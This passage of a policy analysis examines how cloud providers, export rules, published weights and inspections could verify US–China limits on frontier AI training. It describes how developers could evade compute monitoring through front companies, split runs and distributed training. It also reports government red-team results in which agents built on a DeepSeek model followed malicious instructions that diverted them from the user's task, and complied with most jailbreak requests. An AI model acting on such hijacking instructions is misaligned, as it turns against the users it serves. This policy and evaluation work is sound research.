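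Suppose a startup asks to rent 32,000 H100s for 90 days in a country that limits training to 10^25 FLOP without a licence. The provider would first check who the customer is and who owns it, so that a developer that had lost its licence could not return under another name. The rule would apply only to orders above a certain size, so most small customers would never face this check.

Once the chips were running, the provider would watch for large training runs. It already counts chip-hours for billing and can estimate training compute from them, although it does not know exactly how efficiently the customer's software uses the chips. A perfectly efficient H100 would perform nearly 10^15 operations a second at 16-bit precision, two and a half times the rate in the table, so the same number of chip-hours could correspond to anything up to about 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP. A government could avoid arguments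 over this by writing the reporting rule in chip-hours.

The provider can also tell training from inference (running a finished model) without reading the customer's data. In training, thousands of chips work in sync day and night, constantly exchanging updates to the weights. Inference uses smaller groups of chips that work independently and are busier when people are awake. Heim and colleagues think providers could probably detect the relevant runs with technical data they already have.

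If the startup had no licence, the provider would report it and could cut off the chips. The scheme's best feature for a restraint commitment is that the provider can stop a training run before there is a finished model to publish or steal. A regulator that relies on developers' own reports may learn about a run only after it has finished.

A provider can also help protect weights that a developer has agreed not to release. A promise against release would fail if a thief copied a model from a data centre and posted it online, so Heim and colleagues want governments to consider stronger security requirements for the companies that host such models. They add that other countries would have to adopt similar rules, or developers would move their training somewhere with less supervision.

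### What American law requires

No federal law requires an American cloud company to report that an American customer is training a large model. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told the Commerce Department to make cloud companies identify foreign customers and report those who trained highly capable models. The department proposed a rule in January 2024 but had not finalized it when President Trump revoked the order a year later.

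California's vetoed bill, SB 1047, came closer to a full scheme. It would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers, whether foreign or American, who rented enough computing power to train a covered model, and to be able to shut down their runs. SB 53 has no such provision.

Export law has gone furthest, but it restricts customers by nationality, regardless of what they train. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), the Commerce Department's export control office, reminded exporters in May that they need a licence to send advanced chips to any company based in China, or with a parent company there, even if the chips are going to a third country. Until recently, though, a developer in Hangzhou could rent American chips in Malaysia that it was not allowed to buy, and train a model on them. The bureau had decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that selling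 computing capacity over the internet was not an export, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November, closes most of that gap. A company needs a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if it knows the centre will provide significant computing power to companies from China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. If the data centre takes on such a customer later, its operator needs a licence then. Operators and chip exporters must investigate who owns and controls their customers. Those already serving Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The bureau exempted systems that recommend products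 and posts on shopping sites and social media.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, or about 15,800 units, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s.

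The rule's 760-chip limit is strict. In 90 days, that many chips could perform about 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, less than DeepSeek used for V3, and they would need more than ten years to reach 10^26. The rule counts capacity across "linked data centers", facilities that share work over a network, which should prevent an operator from splitting one large customer among several of its buildings. But a customer that rented 700 chips from each of several unconnected operators might stay below the limit at each one. The rule also appears to leave out chips that have never left the United States, since it controls exports and transfers of chips abroad.

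The bureau had already attached customer checks to some direct sales. In January 2026 it began reviewing applications to export Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them (the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026)). Applicants must describe how the buyer will identify its own customers and list intended remote users in China and certain other countries, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*.

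ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues for going further, on the grounds that without a scheme for identifying customers, Washington cannot know how Chinese companies use computing or get around the existing controls.

None of this restrains an American developer, who can rent a million chips without telling the government. Beijing also would not treat the November rule as part of a bargain, since Washington imposed it on Chinese companies for its own reasons. But the rule makes operators in dozens of countries learn who their large customers are, which is the expensive part of any reporting scheme. Washington could extend it by requiring American operators to identify all their customers and report training runs above an agreed size. A rule about renting chips would also be easier to defend under the First Amendment than a rule requiring a licence to publish weights.

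### What Chinese law requires

China already requires cloud companies to verify the real identity of anyone who buys their services, under a 2022 law against telecom and online fraud. The companies also need a telecommunications licence from the industry ministry. Under the Cybersecurity Law, network operators have to keep logs for at least six months and help the police and security services with investigations. Neither the two laws nor the October draft catalogue sets a training-run size at which a provider must report a customer.

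Beijing could probably enforce a promise on the largest training runs without a new statute. Three state-owned companies, China Telecom, China Mobile and China Unicom, operate large clouds, and the government can instruct their managers directly. It could summon executives from Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei, as it has done in other industries.

China's licensing system is weakest when Chinese developers use computing abroad. A developer that rents chips from a Malaysian company is training outside that system, and Beijing may have no record of the training run. The American rule could help Beijing keep a promise by pushing these developers back to data centres in China, where Chinese officials can monitor them. But that would make them harder for Washington to monitor, because an American rule doesn't give US officials access to customer records at a Huawei data centre.

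### When the developer owns the chips

The comparison with banks assumes that the provider and the customer are different companies. At the frontier they often aren't. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing five leading American developers used at the end of 2025, for research and training as well as for serving customers:

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | Main owners of the chips |
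|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | SpaceXAI |

The estimates are rough, and Google DeepMind's true figure could be between 1 million and 2.5 million. But the pattern of ownership is clear enough to show who could report on whom. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing power, so a cloud company could report on them, whereas Google, Meta and SpaceXAI would be reporting on themselves.

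Heim and colleagues anticipated this and would apply the same duties to computing that a company supplies to its own developers, so that nobody could escape them by calling a training run internal. This closes the legal loophole, but others would still have to trust Google's account of what it trained unless an outsider checked it. The six companies that signed the White House Accord have agreed to hire outside auditors. These auditors could compare a developer's reported runs with its chip-hours, though the Accord does not call for this comparison.

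A landlord separate from the developer can also have a conflict of interest. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of the Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2 from xAI, now part of SpaceX, for up to $15 billion a year. A landlord would be reluctant to cut off a customer worth that much. xAI also competes with Anthropic, which would not want a rival to know the size and timing of its training runs. Any reports would therefore have to go to the government in confidence, and the government would need the power to order a shutdown itself.

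Smaller American developers, which are the hardest for officials to track because there are so many of them, still usually rent their computing. Arcee trained Trinity Large on 2,048 Nvidia B300 chips that another company hosted. University groups that need more than their own machines depend on federal supercomputers or commercial clouds. There are plenty of chips for such customers, because the five developers in the table together used less than half of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. A rule for cloud companies would reach many of the startups that state laws leave out, without requiring anything from the startups themselves.

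DeepSeek, by contrast, plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips in its own data centre in Inner Mongolia, TechNode (2026) reported in September. Epoch AI's projection for a new building at Horinger implies that each of these chips has about half the computing power of an H100, so DeepSeek's site would have nearly as much capacity as Horinger has today. DeepSeek intends to use the chips to answer users and has no current plans to train on them. But it could change its mind, and no cloud company would be there to notice. If a promise treated training chips differently from chips that serve users, inspectors would need to check how owners were using them.

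### What a provider can't see

A cloud company can measure how much its customers compute, but not what their models learn. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that, without access to a customer's code and data, a provider cannot currently verify which data the customer trained on or whether the customer ran a particular safety test. They hope "confidential computing" will eventually let customers prove such facts without revealing anything else. Until then, providers can help enforce a limit of 10^25 FLOP, but not a ban on training models that are good at hacking.

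Even training and serving users are becoming harder to tell apart. Reinforcement learning can take as much computing as pre-training, and much of it goes into generating attempts at problems, which looks like answering users. A customer who wanted to deceive a provider could also make training look like ordinary use by accepting somewhat slower training. Heim and colleagues list making detection methods resistant to evasion as an unsolved problem.

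A customer could also split a run of 10^26 FLOP among ten cloud providers. If each supplied 3,200 chips for 90 days, each would see only about 10^25 FLOP. The reporting threshold therefore has to be well below the training limit, and one office has to collect and add up the reports. False names make this harder, as they did when Anthropic investigated distillation. Hiding the rental of 3,200 expensive chips takes more effort than opening a chatbot account, but a well-funded developer could set up ten front companies.

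### Spreading a run across sites

Front companies would be of little use if chips in different places could not work on the same model. Ordinary training is difficult to spread across sites because the chips combine their corrections to the weights after every step. For a model with 72 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, that means exchanging about 144 gigabytes. At one gigabit a second, each exchange would take about 19 minutes, leaving the chips mostly idle in the meantime.

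Researchers have found ways for sites to exchange less data. Each site trains its own copy of the model for, say, 30 steps, calculates how much its weights have changed, and sends the others a compressed version of the changes. If compression makes the message a hundred times smaller, sending it takes about 12 seconds, once every 30 steps. The copies diverge slightly between exchanges, so the method can reduce the model's quality or require extra training.

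Covenant-72B came from the largest run of this kind on the open internet that had been reported by March 2026. Participants in different places trained the 72-billion-weight model on about 1.1 trillion tokens, and none needed a central organiser's approval. By the usual formula, training took 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about a seventh of what DeepSeek used for V3 and less than 1/200 of 10^26 FLOP.

Companies with private fibre between their own campuses can do far more. Google trained Gemini Ultra across several data centres in 2023, using about 5 × 10^25 FLOP by outside estimates. That is the largest multi-site run with a reasonable public estimate, though later ones have probably been larger. Data Center Richness, in *Data Centers 2026*, describes training across buildings and campuses as a growing focus for the industry and points to Google's clusters of sites around Omaha and Columbus.

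Distributed training is therefore a serious problem for a rule based on the number of chips in each building, but a smaller one for a rule based on the number each company controls. A developer could carry out a 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP at a hundred inconspicuous sites with 320 chips each. It would still have to buy or rent 32,000 chips, and the sellers would have records of where they went. Distributed training is most useful to someone who already has chips that no government knows about, such as smuggled ones.

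### Which acts can chips control?

Restricting chips is a poor way to control what happens to a model once it exists. Even Kimi K3 fits on about eighteen chips. Modifying a model can also take very little computing. By the earlier estimate, Perplexity's retraining of R1 took the equivalent of about 31 hours on one H100. Perplexity would have needed several chips to hold the model, but at $2.60 per chip per hour, the total would still have been about $80. A cloud company looking for runs that cost millions of dollars would not notice it.

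Cloud providers have somewhat more influence over large-scale use. A company serving an open-weight model to a million people needs many chips, and the big clouds offer ready-made access to popular open models, so they know which models they are running. A government could order them to drop a dangerous one. That would inconvenience businesses but probably wouldn't stop a hacker with a private copy and a few rented chips.

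The two governments could influence the release of weights by attaching a condition to large chip rentals. A developer that wanted to rent more than 3,200 chips would first agree not to publish its model's weights until an outside laboratory had tested the model. In the United States, this would bring back some of the free-speech problem, because courts are suspicious of officials who use control over one thing to restrict speech about another. The condition would also miss developers that own their chips, but it would reach startups while they still need to rent, before they have weights they can post online for free.

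How long control over chips can be used to restrict training depends on whether the compute threshold rises with the largest training runs or stays fixed. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. In November 2025, its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projected that the largest training run two years later could use around 2.5 million H100-equivalents, two and a half times what all companies in China together owned at the end of 2025. If a promise covered only runs near the frontier, few owners would have enough chips for such a run as long as this trend continued.

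A fixed limit on ability would soon cover many more owners. The world's stock of AI computing roughly tripled in 2025, and by an estimate Barnett cites, the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At those rates, the number of possible runs at the same level of ability grows ninefold each year. If China's stock grew as fast as the world's, the maximum of 31 Chinese owners at the end of 2025 would become about 280 a year later and 2,500 by the end of 2027. The real numbers should be lower, because China's share has been falling and its largest companies buy most of the chips. But a government that promised to hold an ability at today's level for four years would eventually have to look for runs on about 400 H100s, fewer than half as many as Ai2 used to train Olmo 3.

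## Can published weights show whether a country is keeping its promise?

Published weights can prove that a developer broke a promise, but they cannot prove that a country is keeping one, because a developer that trains a forbidden model can keep it private. Anyone who downloads a model can measure its size, test its abilities, roughly estimate its training compute, and sometimes identify the older model it came from. A ban on releasing weights would deprive each government of this evidence when checking the other's promise about training.

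### What an inspector can count

Developers publish weights with a short settings file that describes how the numbers fit together, so an inspector can work out a model's design without the developer's help.

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as an online service on 16 July 2026 and promised to release the weights by 27 July. Until then, developers could not inspect or modify the model (Axios, *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results*, 2026). At launch, Moonshot disclosed the model's total size but not the number of weights it uses for each token, which is the N in the compute formula.

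The published design supplies that number. According to the model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, 92 of the model's 93 layers contain 896 experts each, and 16 of these process any given token. Each expert consists of three tables of 3,584 by 3,072 numbers, or about 33 million weights:

all experts: 92 × 896 × 33 million ≈ 2.72 trillion

experts in use: 92 × 16 × 33 million ≈ 49 billion

The model's other weights, roughly 55 billion, help process every token, so it uses about 104 billion weights for each one. The model card gives the same figure, but an inspector who distrusted Moonshot could have calculated it from the files.

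The files do not include the number of training tokens. NVIDIA (2026), which hosts a copy of K3, lists the size of the model's training data as "Undisclosed".

### Did Huawei's Pangu come from Alibaba's Qwen?

On 30 June 2025 Huawei published Pangu Pro MoE, a model with 72 billion weights. Four days later a little-known group called HonestAGI accused the company of building it from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) argued in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* that Huawei had "upcycled" the smaller model, meaning it had copied the weights into a larger design with many experts and then trained the result further.

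Each layer of a language model has four large tables of weights for attention, the step that compares tokens. For each table, the group calculated the standard deviation, which measures how widely the numbers spread around their average. It plotted these values from the first layer to the last, giving four curves for each model. The group then rescaled the curves to compare only their shapes, and calculated the correlation between different models' curves, where 1 is a perfect match.

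Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B had an average correlation of 0.927, while most pairs in a comparison of twelve models scored between 0.3 and 0.7. The group also tried the method on models known to derive from others. Nvidia's Nemotron version of Llama 3.1 had nearly the same curves as Meta's original, and a model that Alibaba had openly upcycled still resembled its smaller parent.

Huawei denied the accusation the next day. Its Noah's Ark Lab said that Pangu was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", as quoted in The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). Zhang (2025) reported that the accusers had also found a copyright notice naming Alibaba's Qwen team in Huawei's published code. Huawei replied that it had followed the relevant standards when referencing other companies' open-source code, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei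 Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. Developers often reuse code, so the notice is weak evidence about where the weights came from. The analysis later disappeared from GitHub, though The Decoder found an archived copy.

The match between the curves is suspicious, but it is not proof. Some pairs of Alibaba's own models scored as high as 0.9, and twelve models are too few to show how often unrelated ones would reach 0.927. The group also acknowledges that the method may not work for models with fewer than a billion weights.

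Whether a model was built from an earlier one matters to a restraint commitment because it changes the compute total. Pangu uses 16 billion weights at a time, and Huawei reported training it on 13 trillion tokens, which would take about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. If Huawei had started from Qwen2.5-14B, a cumulative count like California's would add the roughly 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP Alibaba had already used, more than doubling the total.

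Newer methods examine how a model behaves internally. *AttnDiff* (2026) changes one word in a prompt so that the word contradicts the rest, then records how the model's attention shifts. Attention shifts in similar ways in models with a common ancestor. Outsiders need the weights to measure this, because companies that sell access to closed models do not normally show customers the attention scores.

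Neither method is likely to detect distillation. A developer that trains its own base model on Claude's answers doesn't copy Claude's weights, so a fingerprint would point to the base model rather than to Claude.

### Estimating the training compute

Once an inspector knows how many weights a model uses at a time, the only other number needed for a rough estimate is the token count. For V3, the figures in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) give the total used in earlier comparisons:

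6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

DeepSeek also reported using 2.788 million chip-hours, which allows a check. Its chips were Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) explains that Nvidia slowed the connections between the chips and one kind of high-precision arithmetic that language models don't need. At the H100's top 16-bit speed of about 9.9 × 10^14 operations a second, a figure given by codepointer, in *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, DeepSeek's chip-hours could have produced at most:

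2.788 million × 3,600 seconds × 9.9 × 10^14 ≈ 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP

The estimate for V3 is a third of this, an ordinary level of efficiency for a large training run. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic at 8-bit precision, which doubles the chip's top speed, so the absolute maximum was about 2 × 10^25 operations. The chip-hours therefore rule out a token count more than about six times the reported one. But DeepSeek supplied both numbers, and a developer that lied about one could adjust the other to match.

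The same calculation works for a 2026 model. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that V4-Pro uses 49 billion weights at a time and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. Its training therefore took about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports 32 billion weights in use at a time and 15.5 trillion training tokens for K3's predecessor.

| Model | Weights in use | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of 10^26 |
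|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 | 10% |
| Kimi K3 | 104 billion | Undisclosed | 2.1 × 10^25, if it used as many tokens as V4-Pro | 21% |

K3 would have needed about 160 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 FLOP, the compute threshold in the American state laws and China's draft catalogue. That is nearly five times as many as V4-Pro used, so K3's pre-training was probably below the threshold. But Moonshot could have trained K3 on the same data many times, and nobody could tell that from the size of the files.

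V4-Pro shows how imprecise the method is near a threshold. Its pre-training came within 3% of the EU's 10^25 FLOP, but the formula leaves out the training DeepSeek did afterwards. For V3, later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning took only 5,000 chip-hours, or 0.2% of the total. For V4, DeepSeek trained separate specialist models in fields such as mathematics and programming, improved them with reinforcement learning, and distilled them into one model. If those steps took more than 3% as much compute as pre-training, V4-Pro passed the EU's threshold.

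An inspector who knows a developer's chips but not its token count can estimate training compute from the chips. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Korean model whose developers planned to train it for about 70 days on 512 Nvidia B200s. If the chips ran at a third of their peak 16-bit speed, training would use about 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP. At half the peak, it would use 3.5 × 10^24, so this estimate is also uncertain.

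### How governments test Chinese models

In September 2025 CAISI, the American testing centre, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, some of them private. The largest gaps were in software engineering and hacking, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

CAISI also tested how easily attackers could misuse the models. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as American frontier models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from a user's task. When testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, that model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

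The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the results showed that "American AI dominates". CAISI had also counted how often each model repeated misleading Communist Party narratives. Chinese officials would hardly accept an agency with that mandate as the judge of whether China was keeping a promise. But with open weights, they could run any published test on the same files and dispute the score.

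In April 2026, CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on rented H200 and B200 chips. It first reproduced DeepSeek's own score on a public science test to check that it had set the model up correctly. On a public test of fixing software, V4 Pro solved 74% of the tasks and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 81%. On a private test of translating programs into other programming languages, the scores were 44% and 78%. The tests measure different skills, but the wider gap on the private one is a good reason for inspectors to use questions the developer hasn't seen.

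The British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 jointly and published their results on 23 July 2026, four days before the weights were due. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two main tests. The first used 41 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs programs on web pages in Google's Chrome browser. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. But K3 never reached the most serious stage, in which an attacker can run any code on the target, while the best models reached it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

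The second test was The Last Ones, the simulated corporate network. K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two strongest models in earlier tests had done so in six and seven attempts.

The institutes could run only some of their usual tests because of how K3 was hosted, so their overall estimate of its hacking ability rests on a single benchmark. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, whereas those on the closed American models had to be disabled for testing. If K3's safeguards had blocked the attacks, the testers would have needed Moonshot's help to turn them off. Testers who have the weights can turn off safeguards themselves and retrain the model to see what a hostile modifier could make of it, without the developer learning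 what they tested.

Official testing can be fast, but governments sometimes delay releasing the results. A former State Department official recalls in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release in January 2025, but the results "languish[ed]" for months while the Commerce Department's leaders hesitated. K3 was the first Chinese model to receive its own assessment from the British institute. Two governments that relied on such tests would need to agree on a deadline for reporting the results.

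### Models that stay private

A published model may have been trained partly to imitate a much larger one that nobody outside the company has seen. In April 2025 Meta published Llama 4 Maverick, which uses 17 billion weights at a time and was trained on about 22 trillion tokens, which takes roughly 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Meta had distilled it partly from Behemoth, an unpublished model it was still training. Behemoth used 288 billion weights at a time, and Meta described a training set of more than 30 trillion tokens. Training on all of it would take at least 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP, over twenty times as much as Maverick. Meta announced Behemoth's size and role, but an inspector with only Maverick's weights would have had no reliable way to discover them.

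Chinese developers also train models they don't release. Moonshot trained nine teacher models and distilled them into K3, according to genaiassembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*. For training and testing, Moonshot created 51.2 million sandboxes, small isolated computers in which a model can practise tasks. That figure suggests a lot of reinforcement learning, but an inspector can't convert it into FLOP without knowing how much text the models generated in each sandbox.

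Outsiders can sometimes learn more from a developer's accounts than from its models. Epoch AI used financial disclosures from MiniMax and Z.ai to compare the cost of their final training runs with their total spending on computing. It matched each period's spending with the models released a quarter later. A private company such as DeepSeek does not have to publish such accounts.

Test scores are a poor substitute for missing information about training, because they make an efficient developer seem to have used more compute than it did, as happened with DeepSeek's V2. In DeepSeek's own tests, the base model described in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) performed about as well as V4-Pro's, although it uses at most 16 billion weights at a time, compared with V4-Pro's 49 billion. DeepSeek attributes part of the improvement to better training data. Distillation can also lead an inspector to overestimate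 how much compute a developer used.

If a country's developers publish no model above an agreed limit, they may be obeying it, or they may be running a forbidden model on their own servers. The published weights would be the same in both cases.

### What a ban on release would hide

If the United States and China agreed that their developers would not publish the weights of models above a certain level of ability, Chinese companies would keep their best models on their own servers, as most leading American companies already do. American testers might still be able to buy access, but they could no longer count a model's weights, check them for traces of an older model or retrain them.

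A ban on releasing weights would take away American officials' most convenient way of following Chinese progress. Chinese officials would lose little information, because they have never been able to download Claude or the models behind ChatGPT.

A ban on releasing weights would probably deprive inspectors of little evidence of violations, because a developer that secretly broke a limit on training would be unlikely to publish the result. Inspectors would mainly lose a record of ordinary progress. Published models help them estimate how much ability developers can get from a given amount of compute, which they need to know to lower a compute threshold as methods improve. They would also lose a possible clue when a developer stops publishing. If DeepSeek stopped today, American officials would want to know why, but they would have no reason to ask if a ban required it to stop.

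The ban could preserve some of this record if it let developers keep publishing weaker models. The two governments could require each release to include its token count and chip-hours. Models above the limit would need some other form of inspection.

### Checking chips as well

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, set out how governments could check each other's training without anyone publishing a model. Drawing on earlier research and 18 expert interviews, they divide the problem in two. Inspectors have to confirm that the training runs a country declares are what it says they are, and that it has no undeclared ones. For this they propose six sources of evidence:

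- security features built into AI chips, which could record what the chips do;
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips;
- sensors that measure things such as a data centre's power use;
- programmes that protect and reward whistleblowers;
- interviews with staff;
- ordinary intelligence work.

A developer could declare a training run and save copies of the weights at intervals. Inspectors would pick one interval, repeat that stretch of training on a small cluster that both governments trust, and check whether the result matches the next saved copy. They would then compare the data centre's power readings with the amount of computing the developer declared. If the data centre did much more computing than that, they would ask what the rest was for.

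Much of this technology does not exist yet. Baker and colleagues think a determined government could get around the chip features and monitoring devices until researchers make substantial progress on them. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start much sooner, but nobody knows how well they would work with staff who are loyal or afraid. Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute were more hopeful in their 2024 report on verifying AI agreements. They argued that greater access, such as physical inspections of data centres, can often replace missing technology, but this would require governments to let foreign inspectors into some of their most valuable buildings.

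Baker and colleagues treat public information as a supplement to these six sources. Published weights would be unusually useful because inspectors could compare them with what they found in the data centre. The last saved copy from a declared run should lead to the model the developer published. If a developer declared the 2.788 million chip-hours that V3 took, but the data centre's records showed 10 million, more than 7 million would need another explanation. The developer might have used them to run experiments, serve customers or train a second model.

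Governments can also use published weights to check developers too small for chip inspections. The proposal covers projects that use thousands of chips for several months. DeepSeek pre-trained V3 on 2,048 chips in less than two months, which is at the edge of that range. Most university groups and startups are far below it. If they publish their models, a government can test the models without sending an inspector.

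Testers could examine a model above a release limit on a trusted cluster of the kind Baker and colleagues propose. The developer would load the weights onto machines that both governments had examined and that had no outside connection. Testers from the other country could run their private questions and retrain the model there, then leave with only the scores. This would give them most of what they now get from publication, without the weights being published. But they would still have to trust that the developer had brought its strongest model, so they would also need the data-centre records.
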